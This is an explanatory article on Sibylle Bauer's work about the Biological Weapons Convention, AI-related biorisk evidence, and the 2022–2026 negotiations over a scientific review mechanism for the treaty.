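# Sibylle Bauer on the Biological Weapons Convention and the review of science and technology

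## Who is Sibylle Bauer, and what does the Biological Weapons Convention lack?

Sibylle Bauer is a German political scientist who directs research on armament and disarmament at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has studied weapons, conflict and arms control since 1966. Part of her work concerns the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. Her main argument is that ministries, universities and treaty bodies handle biology, computing and other fields separately, even though the technologies increasingly interact, so they can miss risks that arise where two fields meet. With two SIPRI colleagues, she has proposed a scientific advisory board for the BWC, a fixed group of experts who would advise member states on how new science affects the ban.

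### From export control to biology

Bauer joined SIPRI in 2003. She holds a doctorate in political science from the Free University of Brussels and the Free University of Berlin. Her SIPRI biography, *Dr Sibylle Bauer*, lists her expertise as export control, non-proliferation and the transparency of arms transfers. She used to manage SIPRI's Dual-use and Arms Trade Control Programme, where she designed and ran capacity-building work in Europe and South East Asia. As Director of Studies, Armament and Disarmament, she is now responsible for research ranging from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to military spending. She also chairs the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. SIPRI and five other institutes jointly manage the consortium, which coordinates a wider network of European think tanks. SIPRI (2026) still listed her in both posts on 25 November, in its account of the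 consortium's annual conference in Brussels, where she made the closing remarks.

A dual-use item can serve peaceful or hostile purposes. A fermenter, for instance, can grow the ingredients of a vaccine or a pathogen meant for a weapon. Under export control, a company or university needs a government licence before it sends such an item, or the knowledge of how to make it, to another country. Most of Bauer's writing is about export control. The earliest publications in her SIPRI biography, from 2001, deal with European arms policy. In 2003 and 2005 she wrote about the EU's code of conduct on arms exports, and in 2007 she and A. Wetter compared, for a British parliamentary committee, how EU countries punish violations of export control law.

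Bauer came to biology later, by way of technology. Her main text on it is *Bio Plus X* (2019), by Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, a report on what happens to biological arms control when biotechnology combines with 3D printing, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. The report calls this "convergence", acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition, and treats it as a matter of degree. Chemistry and biology already overlap heavily, while 3D printing and biology meet only in particular applications, such as printing living tissue. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for the work. SIPRI launched the report at the ministry's arms control conference in Berlin on 15 March 2019, and Bauer then moderated the session on biotechnologies, as SIPRI (2019) reported.

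None of the three authors has a listed speciality in the life sciences. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*, a page on the institute's staff, lists Bauer's specialities as dual-use and arms trade control, arms transfers, nuclear arms control, emerging technology and gender perspectives on disarmament. Kolja Brockmann works on export controls, missiles and 3D printing, and Vincent Boulanin on AI and autonomous weapons. For the science, they relied on interviews with officials and technical experts and on three briefing papers by outside specialists. They are therefore more authoritative on rules and institutions than on what a laboratory can do.

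Bauer wrote the other relevant text, *New technologies and armament* (2020), alone. The essay, published in the Dutch foreign affairs magazine Clingendael Spectator, discusses hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and human control of weapons, but it gives biology only a few sentences and never names the BWC. The specific proposals for the treaty are therefore joint work with Brockmann and Boulanin, while Bauer has made the general complaint about compartments both with them and alone.

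| Date | Text | Authors | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | "Export controls", in the *Routledge Handbook of Nuclear Proliferation and Policy* | Bauer | Export controls in the nuclear field |
| November 2015 | *Data and Information Collection for EU Dual-Use Export Control Policy Review* | SIPRI and Ecorys | Evidence for the review of EU dual-use rules |
| November 2017 | "3D printing and missile technology controls" | Brockmann and Bauer | 3D printing and missile-related exports |
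| 2018 | "The export control regimes", in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2018* | Bauer and others | Groups of states that coordinate export controls |
| March 2019 | *Bio Plus X* | Brockmann and colleagues (Bauer and Boulanin) | Biotechnology combined with 3D printing, AI and robotics |
| July 2020 | *New technologies and armament* | Bauer | Arms control and new technology in general |

The November 2015 study is credited only to the two organisations, so it counts as SIPRI's work and not as a statement of Bauer's own views.

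Her views on biological weapons come from these publications. Recent SIPRI positions on the BWC are not necessarily hers, because colleagues have represented the institute at the treaty's meetings in Geneva. Wilfred Wan, who directs SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, chaired a side event that SIPRI and the British government held at the review conference in December 2022. SIPRI's account of that event said that much had already changed since *Bio Plus X*, and four more years have now passed. According to SIPRI, Wan also moderated a side event in December 2025, where Miranda Smith presented research on how new technologies could support the treaty and Filippa Lentzos sat on the panel. Lentzos also wrote the chapter on biological weapons in the institute's 2026 yearbook. Bauer helped to present that yearbook at the Swedish Parliament in June 2026, but SIPRI (2026) lists the session's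 topics as nuclear arms control, military AI and space.

### What the treaty bans

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them.

Article I closes that loophole. Members agree never to develop, make, acquire or keep germs and toxins that lack a "justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

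The treaty defines what it bans by purpose rather than by a list of germs, an approach known as the general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may lawfully keep and grow the bacterium that causes anthrax to test a vaccine, but if it grows the same bacterium to release it against people, the state responsible is in breach. Quantity also matters, because an amount far beyond what vaccine research requires has no peaceful justification. Defining the ban by purpose keeps it from going out of date, since a pathogen designed next year would fall under Article I as soon as the purpose was hostile, without any amendment.

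The drawback is that purpose is hard to see. In *Bio Plus X*, Brockmann and colleagues suggest that asking whether a state has the capability to mount a biological attack is often more useful than asking whether it has a stockpile. A state can gain that capability from an offensive weapons programme, but also from legitimate biodefence, life science research or industrial work with biological agents, and the knowledge looks much the same in each case. They add that the treaty prohibits development but is much vaguer about research. An export licensing officer faces a similar problem with a dual-use machine, because its design reveals little about the buyer's intentions.

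Under other articles, members must destroy any biological weapons they have or divert them to peaceful purposes (Article II), must not pass them on or help anyone make them (Article III), and must take the measures needed to enforce the ban at home (Article IV). But Article X commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Governments still disagree about where that commitment ends and the duty not to assist a weapons programme begins. In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describe controls on transfers as deeply contested at the August 2026 talks.

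Nearly every state has joined the BWC, which had 189 members in September 2025 according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025), a background paper from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office in Geneva that serves the treaty. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same figure for December 2025. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, Lentzos's chapter in the SIPRI yearbook, gives 190. Taiwan probably explains the difference, since the membership figure in *Bio Plus X* included both China and Taiwan, which deposited separate instruments of ratification. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* (2024), and Israel is among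 the few states that have done neither.

About every five years, the members hold a review conference to assess how the treaty is working and take decisions by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The ninth conference met in Geneva in November and December 2022, and the tenth must take place by 2027. In the years between, members hold a three-day annual meeting on the budget, the programme of work and progress in getting the remaining states to join. The Ninth Review Conference also set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which drafts proposals for the members to consider. The need for consensus also limits what members can do between review conferences. Lentzos describes the 2025 annual meeting as largely a procedural deadlock, in which members failed to agree on matters of substance.

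### Three gaps

The treaty has no system for verifying that members comply, no standing scientific body and only a tiny staff. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the first two problems in a video message to the Working Group on 7 December 2026. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 maintain a larger staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its inspectors check what states declare, and its director can call on a scientific advisory board.

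A BWC member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V. It can also ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI, but any of the five permanent members can veto the investigation. The UN Secretary-General can also send a fact-finding team at the request of a UN member state, but only to investigate the alleged use of a weapon. This is of little help against a secret programme that has not yet led to an attack.

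Members ordinarily rely on each other's declarations. In 1986 they agreed to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as research laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. These reports are the treaty's only reporting mechanism, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024) told the Security Council committee that oversees Resolution 1540, a 2004 measure meant to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted for a single year was 113. About four in ten members submitted nothing that year, and no inspector checks the reports that are submitted.

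In their summary of the BWC's challenges, Brockmann and colleagues name the neglect of convergence, the shortage of money, the lack of mechanisms for monitoring science and technology, and geopolitical tensions. They do not include verification, which many critics of the treaty would put first.

The lack of a scientific body matters more for the BWC than it would for a treaty with a fixed list of agents. The BWC bans weapons by purpose, so it covers new agents automatically, but someone still has to notice when a new technique makes a prohibited weapon easier to build or hide. When *Bio Plus X* appeared, this was left to individual governments, which could submit working papers to the treaty's meetings. Guterres's message shows that the members had still not created a permanent body by December 2026.

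The convention also has a small staff. The 2006 review conference decided to create the Implementation Support Unit, and in 2022 the members agreed to enlarge it from three people to four. The unit organises meetings, handles the annual reports, runs a database that matches requests for assistance with offers, and encourages the remaining states to join. It sits within the UN's disarmament office, but all its money comes from the treaty's members, who do not always pay. In 2018 they had to shorten their annual meeting because of arrears.

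Brockmann and colleagues saw a stark mismatch between the unit's resources and its range of tasks, which in 2019 included no specific responsibility for reviewing science and technology. They warned that if the BWC lacked the meeting time or the means to examine new science properly, governments might take their discussions of bioterrorism and laboratory security to other forums, and the treaty would lose its central place in biological arms control.

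## Why does she think AI and other new technologies strain the treaty?

Bauer points out that researchers now store genetic sequences as digital files, send them abroad electronically and use them to make living organisms in a laboratory, while AI helps them interpret the growing amount of data. Governments still divide arms control into nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons, so a risk that involves both biology and computing can end up being no one's responsibility.

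Bauer put the point most briefly in *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019), SIPRI's press statement for the March 2019 release of *Bio Plus X*. She said that treaty structures and the arrangements inside ministries "do not correspond to today's technical realities". The joint report contains nearly the same sentence. Boulanin made the press statement's more alarming claim about AI, that it could help make a biological agent more transmissible or virulent.

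### Connected technologies, separate offices

Bauer explains this more fully in the 2020 essay. Ministries assign technologies to different departments, and each treaty has its own meetings and experts. University career paths and course structures also discourage people from working across disciplines. As a result, Bauer argues, there are no "natural spaces to explore these interconnections".

Hospitals and health apps, for example, collect genomic and medical records, which criminals could steal for fraud or extortion. Brockmann and colleagues warned that terrorists could also use stolen records to design a weapon against people with particular genes, though they called such weapons hypothetical. A data protection authority would probably treat the theft as a privacy matter and the police as a crime, while a diplomat at a BWC meeting might never hear of it. In 2019 Brockmann and colleagues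 found that companies and governments had barely begun to consider the security of genomic data as a privacy issue, let alone a biological weapons issue.

Bauer adds that technology blurs distinctions that arms control relies on, such as those between offensive and defensive, civilian and military, or war and peace. Her examples are cyberattacks and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The distinction between offence and defence matters most for the BWC. *Bio Plus X* reproduces a list by Lentzos that includes a growing grey area between permitted defensive work and banned offensive work.

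The technology has also spread to more people. Companies and universities in a growing number of countries now make many of the key advances, and amateurs run biology experiments in community laboratories. Bauer wants governments to involve all of them in arms control, though she acknowledges that controls can discourage peaceful research. Brockmann and colleagues defended the amateurs against their reputation for recklessness, noting that groups in Europe and North America had agreed on codes of ethics in 2011. But Brockmann and colleagues also thought those groups paid too little attention to how new technology might change the risks.

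Bauer calls her remedy "decompartmentalising". She expects institutions to resist it, and she thinks policymakers, lawyers, engineers and scientists would first have to find a common language. She also suggests basing some new agreements on a principle, such as protecting civilians or keeping humans in control of weapons, rather than on one kind of weapon. She does not explain how this would work for biology, and it seems better suited to autonomous weapons, which have no treaty of their own.

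Some forums discussed risks that fall between fields, but nobody had a clear mandate to act on them. Since 2014, scientists and policy experts have met every two years at the Spiez Convergence workshops in Switzerland. Participants have briefed the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls on items relevant to chemical and biological weapons. By 2019, BWC delegates had also heard about 3D printing at side events, but no member had submitted a working paper on it. They had discussed drones and remotely operated laboratories too, but those discussions had produced no concrete guidance.

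Bauer blames technology for only some of arms control's troubles. In 2020 she attributed the partial collapse of arms control agreements to competition between the great powers, and better-connected ministries would do little to change that competition.

### What *Bio Plus X* said about the risks

Brockmann and colleagues wrote mainly about machine learning, in which software learns patterns from large data sets. They identified three ways it might increase the danger from biological weapons.

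One concern was that, while past weapons programmes targeted places, an attacker with enough genomic and health data might design an agent that harmed only certain people, because of their genes, past vaccinations or weaknesses in their immune systems. The authors relied on a 2018 study by the US National Academies, which found that this idea, long dismissed as implausible, might become more feasible. They still did not consider it an urgent or major risk, because such a weapon would take a lot of money and expertise, and an attacker who wants to kill a particular person can use a gun or poison.

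AI might also make dangerous agents easier to develop by helping someone predict which changes would make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The remaining risk is the theft of biological data, which becomes more likely as more companies collect such data and store them online.

The authors treated robotics and 3D printing similarly. Laboratory robots can run many more experiments in less time, and cheap drones could spread an agent, but preparing an agent that survives storage, sunlight and heat remains difficult. They knew of no case of anyone using a drone to spread a weaponised biological agent. 3D printers can make laboratory equipment, drone parts and living tissue for tests, but most attackers could get what they needed more easily by other means. The authors rated the risk from 3D printing as moderate.

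### Why the authors urged restraint

Much of this caution rests on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions alone. A beginner can read every step of a laboratory procedure and still fail to notice that the cells in a dish are dying. After designing an agent on a computer, someone still has to produce it, keep it stable and make enough of it. Brockmann and colleagues thought that most terrorist groups lacked this expertise and would struggle to find it. If they were right, AI most helps people who already have laboratories and trained staff.

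They also expected AI to help defenders. Software could combine health records, social media posts and other data to spot an outbreak early, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University had already built a program that searched social media for unusual symptoms. AI might also help investigators tell an engineered organism from a natural one, which could take weeks in 2019. But it is often hard to explain how a machine learning system reached its answer. Ralf Trapp, an independent expert whom they consulted, doubted that the UN Security Council would accept such an answer as proof of who was responsible for an attack.

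These were informed judgements, not measurements. The authors drew on the interviews, the three commissioned papers, published literature, their own earlier research and a session on "Bio plus X" at the Stockholm Security Conference in September 2018. Two external reviewers commented on the draft. The authors did not define a low or moderate risk. They cited the commissioned papers as unpublished, so readers could not check those papers. The analysis of AI drew on a narrow range of sources. Much of it came from the National Academies study and from articles co-written by Eleonore Pauwels, who had also written one of the commissioned papers.

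### Can a chatbot replace practical skill?

In 2019 no AI system could coach a beginner through a difficult experiment. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt this, so they might weaken the barrier that *Bio Plus X* relied on.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out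 which materials they needed. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Only four people with AI and five without it did, far fewer than anyone had expected.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
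| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI did seem to help with growing cells, although the difference was statistically significant only among the 128 people who attended regularly. AI users also tended to get further before they failed, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results for all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

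Some of these results support the tacit knowledge argument. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. The cell-growing task is evidence against the argument. The researchers had expected it to be hard because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which students usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Some failures also had causes other than a lack of practical skill. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could correct such mistakes without improving anyone's practical skills.

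The trial was too small to settle the question. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project. On the other hand, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine, so more practised users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

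### What newer models can do

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests its newer models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it introduced safeguards against both risks.

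Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for the next version, Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon. Anthropic revised this threshold in August 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so it may have judged Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 by slightly different tests.

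In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, quotes results from an exercise in which participants used the model on scientific problems. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 people who worked on it said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but doubted that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

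These results do not contradict the trial, because AI may save specialists weeks of reading and calculation while beginners still fail at laboratory work. The evidence is also weaker than the trial's, because Anthropic was assessing its own product and the time savings are estimates by participants and graders, with no comparison group.

Neither the trial nor this exercise settles whether *Bio Plus X* was right about AI and the design of pathogens. Its prediction depends more on tools trained on biological data, and Hong and colleagues tested only general-purpose models. They note that newer specialised systems, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and planning experiments. Anthropic has begun to test design more directly, adding a task in May 2026 in which a model designs RNA sequences. A good score would not show that anyone could turn a design into a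 working weapon.

Evidence from real use of AI is limited but worrying. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. The headline goes too far, since Leong's own summary refers only to "potentially dangerous biological research". Even so, the users were trained scientists, as *Bio Plus X* would lead one to expect. Gounder also points out that Anthropic blocked the conversations although no law required it to. That fits Bauer's point that private companies now make decisions that arms control institutions were not designed to oversee.

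### What has dated since 2019

The description of AI is the most outdated. Brockmann and colleagues wrote that machine learning worked reliably only on the tasks it was built for. They also thought that only a shortage of AI experts or data would hold back a state or group trying to advance in AI. Today people can use a powerful general-purpose model without either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the same underlying model designed working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic offers it to the public as Fable, with biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser limits.

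At a workshop in January 2023, SIPRI asked more than 25 experts to consider genome editing, vaccine development, nanotechnology and digital tools. It cited the speed of Covid-19 vaccine development as a sign of how fast biotechnology was advancing, and said that nobody yet fully understood what this meant for security.

The warning against exaggeration holds up better, at least for beginners, because the 2025 trial suggests that practical work remained a serious obstacle even with AI help. The broader claim that a lack of expertise would hold back most attackers now needs more qualification, since Anthropic says its own models can help with known weapons. The trial used older models and tested only beginners, so it cannot show how much the barrier has fallen since.

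### Does the treaty already cover new technology?

A sceptic could reply that none of this strains the BWC, because the general-purpose criterion already covers a weapon designed with AI. Bauer would probably accept much of this argument. In her 2020 essay, she wrote of the laws of war that new technologies create unfamiliar situations but do not fundamentally change the law that applies.

But officials have to understand a technology before they can apply the ban to it. For example, a laboratory might use AI to predict how a virus could evolve. The work could help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and someone has to judge whether the laboratory's explanation makes sense. Members must also enforce the ban at home, and a health ministry cannot tell from the words "hostile purposes" which laboratories, databases or online services to watch. Brockmann and colleagues concluded that governments and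 international institutions struggled to understand new technologies well enough to make such decisions.

This answers the sceptic's legal point, but it does not prove that the BWC needs a new body. A country with many biologists and AI specialists can get advice at home, provided its ministries talk to one another. Countries with few such experts have more reason to want the shared advice that the proposed scientific advisory board would provide.

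## What scientific review does she propose, and what have states done about it?

Since 2022, BWC members have been negotiating a scientific body that would be larger and under more government control than the board Bauer, Brockmann and Boulanin proposed. On 7 December 2026 they met in Geneva for the last scheduled week of talks. They had already agreed on most of the text, including most of the part on science, but none of it is final until they agree on the whole report.

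### How members reviewed science in 2019

Article XII of the BWC requires members to consider new science and technology when they review how the treaty is working. For decades they did little to study these developments between review conferences. A temporary group looked at technology in 1992 and 1993, but only as part of a wider study of possible verification measures. In 2012, members began a more systematic review by discussing new science at their meetings between review conferences.

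Brockmann and colleagues acknowledged that this had led to much more discussion but thought the process was poor. Governments submitted working papers voluntarily, often so close to a meeting that other delegations had little time to consult their own scientists. The same few states wrote most of the papers and did most of the talking. Outside experts could address the official meeting if the chair invited them or a government included them in its delegation, but most of their real discussions with diplomats took place at side events and poster sessions. The authors also doubted that the meetings were long enough for deeper discussion, even with more states taking part, and especially if arrears shortened them again, as in 2018.

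In August 2018 the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) gave the BWC's meeting of experts a report by the Chemical Weapons Convention's scientific advisory board. The BWC had no equivalent body to write one.

### The board they proposed

The chemical weapons board has 25 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They report regularly on new science, answer requests for advice and write a longer study for the review conference held every five years. They can also set up temporary working groups to bring in specialists.

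Brockmann and colleagues recommended a similar board for the BWC. Its members would come from many fields and would also follow advances outside biotechnology. This part of the proposal most directly answers Bauer's complaint about compartments, because a robotics engineer and a virologist would have to assess the same development together. The board would judge how new technology could affect the making or use of biological weapons and would suggest policies if asked. Brockmann and colleagues made the recommendation in one short paragraph and did not explain who would choose the experts, who would pay for them or what would happen if they disagreed. Negotiators have since spent much of their time on these questions.

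The authors also wanted members to be able to take some decisions between review conferences. Reports of BWC meetings would highlight the proposals that everyone supported and also list those that lacked consensus, so that one government could no longer keep an idea off the record. For this they cited Lentzos's work for the SIPRI yearbook. They called for greater involvement by outside groups, new ways to build trust about the purpose of biodefence programmes, and a stronger role for the BWC in writing guidelines on research that others could easily misuse.

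### An older idea, and three ways to do it

In 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called for better scientific advice under the BWC. SIPRI published a study by John Hart and Ralf Trapp on science and the treaty in December 2011, and Gregory Koblentz and Lentzos argued in 2016 for a more systematic review. By 2019 most members supported some improvement but could not agree on the practical details. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) later set out several options with their costs. In August 2026 it was still working on the design, and UNIDIR (2026) describes two discussions it held with the ISU alongside the official talks.

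Members could choose a small board like the one in *Bio Plus X*, an open-ended body to which every state may send an expert, or a hybrid of the two. The main trade-offs come from how many experts there are and who picks them.

| | Small expert board | Open-ended body | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Strongest, if members choose experts on merit | Weakest, because each government picks its own expert | Depends on how members choose the smaller group |
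| Inclusiveness | Most states have no expert on it | Every state can take part | Every state can take part in the first stage |
| Cost | Travel and meetings for a few dozen people | Large meetings, with interpretation | Two sets of meetings and more staff |
| Speed | Fastest | Slower, with up to 189 experts | Slowest, because two groups study each topic in turn |

A small board would probably give the best advice for the money. But many governments would have no expert on it and might distrust findings they had no part in. The hybrid is a way to win their support.

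### What the Working Group drafted

In December 2022 the Ninth Review Conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism for reviewing science. Members thereby committed to work on the mechanism but not to create it. They used the same wording for a second mechanism, which would promote international cooperation in peaceful biology, and asked the Working Group to recommend how to set up both. The group also had to consider verification, national laws, confidence-building measures, help for states that suffer an attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances. It had 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and could agree on its report only by consensus.

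Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the group, modelled the science body's reporting powers on those of the chemical weapons board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). He then put forward a complete text, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October. It provides for a hybrid with two permanent parts. Every member could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of its assigned topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then study the same topics, meet twice for three days and write findings and recommendations. The review conference would appoint the committee from government nominees. Members of both bodies would serve as individual experts.

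If governments wanted advice on AI tools for designing proteins, the topic would first have to fall within a broad theme that a review conference had chosen by consensus. The annual meeting in December could then assign it. The Review Group would normally meet within 90 days, the committee would hold its two meetings later in the year, and governments would receive the report the following December. If the topic fell outside the chosen themes, members would have to wait for the next review conference or call a special one.

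Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions and could include specialists from outside the two permanent bodies. But each group would need money and the consent of every government, first to its creation and then to its membership. Governments would give that consent through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if none of them objects before a deadline.

The Reporting Committee closely resembles the board that Brockmann and colleagues wanted, but they proposed nothing like the Review Group. The draft also does less to bring in other fields than they asked. It suggests drawing committee members from research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies" and military organisations. An AI specialist could qualify, since the mechanism is supposed to cover a broad range of specialities, but no seat is reserved for one. Competition for the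 25 places could be strong. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) includes attacks on agriculture and on materiel, as well as risks from AI, among the threats that members need to cover.

Both bodies would also meet in private, and most observers would need the chair's written permission to attend. A company that makes biological design software might still find it easier to reach diplomats at a side event, unless a temporary working group invited it.

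Parts of the draft resemble the other reforms in *Bio Plus X*. The annual meeting could assign topics, appoint the mechanism's chair and manage its budget, so members would take some decisions between review conferences. Experts would record minority views in their reports, but diplomats would not have to list failed proposals in theirs. There is no evidence that Bauer and her co-authors brought any of this about. The draft does not cite them, others had argued for a scientific body years earlier, and Meyer could have copied the chemical weapons board without their help.

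### Why members did not finish in 2025

The review conference had urged the Working Group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. On 8 December that year, members began going through Meyer's latest 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph. CBW Events' *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’* (2025) reported that they had almost finished page 9 by the end of Wednesday. When they closed on Friday they were at the top of page 21, and Meyer said they had agreed on about half the text.

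Richard Guthrie, who writes these reports from Geneva, blamed Iran for much of the repetition. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), he complained that Iran kept proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier discussions. A few delegations also insisted that any new bodies should decide by consensus. Almost all of Friday's debate was about the cooperation mechanism, including who should sit on its steering group. So the science body was stuck partly because it was in the same report as more contentious subjects.

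Members added a session in February 2026, using days they had set aside for August. They discussed both mechanisms again and scheduled evening talks in a small room, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

### Who objected in August 2026

By the August session, Meyer was marking formally agreed text in green and text agreed only in informal talks in yellow. He hoped delegations would quickly give formal agreement to the yellow passages, but they objected to the first one and then to several others that they had accepted in private. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair was visibly frustrated, ended the first day early and told delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted "to be serious".

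They made more progress after Meyer divided them into small groups, and Pakistan led the one on science. Members agreed that the Review Group would report to them every year and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. This could give the larger group more influence than it had in the October 2025 draft, in which the 25-person committee wrote the annual findings. They also agreed on how to create temporary working groups and replace committee members who leave. By the end of the week, the ISU calculated that 93.5% of the whole report was green or yellow.

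Iran and Russia had raised objections at several recent sessions, and a week before the August talks their ministers had agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC, among other subjects. But the United States also held up parts of the text. On the second day it alone would not accept a compromise on geographical representation and gender in choosing scientific experts. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, and opposed letting the cooperation fund take money from donors outside the treaty's membership. The Netherlands wanted to allow such donors because they would include the EU. Russia pressed members to consider its earlier proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad.

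Meyer set aside disputes over the use of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting, and "unilateral coercive measures", which mainly means economic and trade sanctions, so that work on the rest could continue. The argument over sanctions is tied to a much older one about export controls. Consensus and the annual meeting's powers directly affect the science body, so the high percentage of agreed text made the negotiations look closer to success than they were.

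The final session began on 7 December 2026. Guterres urged members to agree on the report that week and to give the new mechanisms the people and money they would need, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported. If members agreed, the proposal for the science body would go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, where they would have to adopt it, again by consensus, before the body could be created. Meyer had warned in August that members might need a way for that conference to put decisions into effect immediately, because some decisions could otherwise have to wait for the next review conference, in 2032.

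Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie thought many governments would then refuse to pay for another four years of talks.

### Would the science body be worth having?

Politics could influence the choice of experts. Governments would nominate everyone on the two permanent bodies, and a government that disliked a candidate for the Reporting Committee could hold up the list at the review conference. As safeguards, the October 2025 draft requires experts to declare conflicts of interest and follow a code of conduct, and it lets the chair and vice-chairs dismiss a member who breaks the code. In August delegates asked what would happen if an expert hid a conflict, but did not settle the question. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, argued that experts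 take such declarations seriously because a false one could ruin their reputation. That is a good reason to trust a university scientist who hopes for future appointments, but it is less reassuring about an employee of a military laboratory, whose career may depend on the government that made the nomination.

Requiring the experts to adopt their reports by consensus could also cause trouble. The reports would include minority views, but the draft does not make clear whether one expert could block a report that already recorded his or her dissent. If so, a government would need only one cooperative expert to suppress an unwelcome finding. CBW Events reports that when the United States rejected a draft agreement on strengthening the treaty in 2001, the consensus rule stopped several other delegations that wanted to carry on negotiating.

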